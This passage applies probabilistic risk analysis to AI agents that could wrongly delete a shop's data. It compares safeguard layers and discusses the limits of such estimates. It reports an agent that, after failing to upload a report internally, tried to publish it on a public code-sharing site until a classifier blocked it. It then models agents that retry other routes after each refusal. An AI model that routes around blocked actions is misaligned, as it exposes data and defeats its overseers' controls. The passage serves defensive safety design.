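The main objection is that the calculation covers only the causes somebody has listed. In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) argue that this makes probabilistic risk analysis impractical for systems built on language models, especially when attackers can adapt. They recommend measures that do not need probabilities, such as fail-safe designs and parts that absorb damage.

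An unlisted cause can easily outweigh the listed ones. If an agent overwrites the shop's prices once in ten years in a way that none of the four layers covers, the true total is 0.1425 losses a year, and a separate credential reduces it only to about 0.101. That removes less than a third of the risk, but the shop, counting only the listed causes, would think it had made its data 50 times safer.

The numbers also go out of date whenever the model changes, as Bensalem and colleagues note. In a later test by Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused no harm in five of the rebuilt incidents where at least four of the earlier models had repeated the harm. If the shop replaces its model every six months, it will see only two or three wrong deletions from each model.

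Agents can also respond to a failed or blocked action by trying another route. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If the shop's agents tried one other route after every refusal, and the classifier missed 17% of those attempts too, 31% of wrong deletions would get through. The expected interval between losses would fall from 24 years to 13.

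These objections rule out treating "one in 1,200 years" as a forecast, but they weaken a comparison between designs less. The 50-fold gain from a separate credential is the same whether agents attempt five or 500 wrong deletions a year, and whether the classifier misses 17% or 81%, because those rates are the same for both designs. Gutfraind and Bier also accept that probabilities may become more useful as data accumulate.

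The shop could use the comparison to decide which pair of layers to separate first. Separating the backup divides the listed losses by 50, and separating the preview divides them by 10. Each factor is 1 divided by that layer's miss rate. The shop should therefore deal with the credential first, as long as restoring a backup fails less often than an engineer overlooks a bad deletion. It can test that with a few restore drills and some previews containing planted bad deletions, without knowing how often its agents go wrong.
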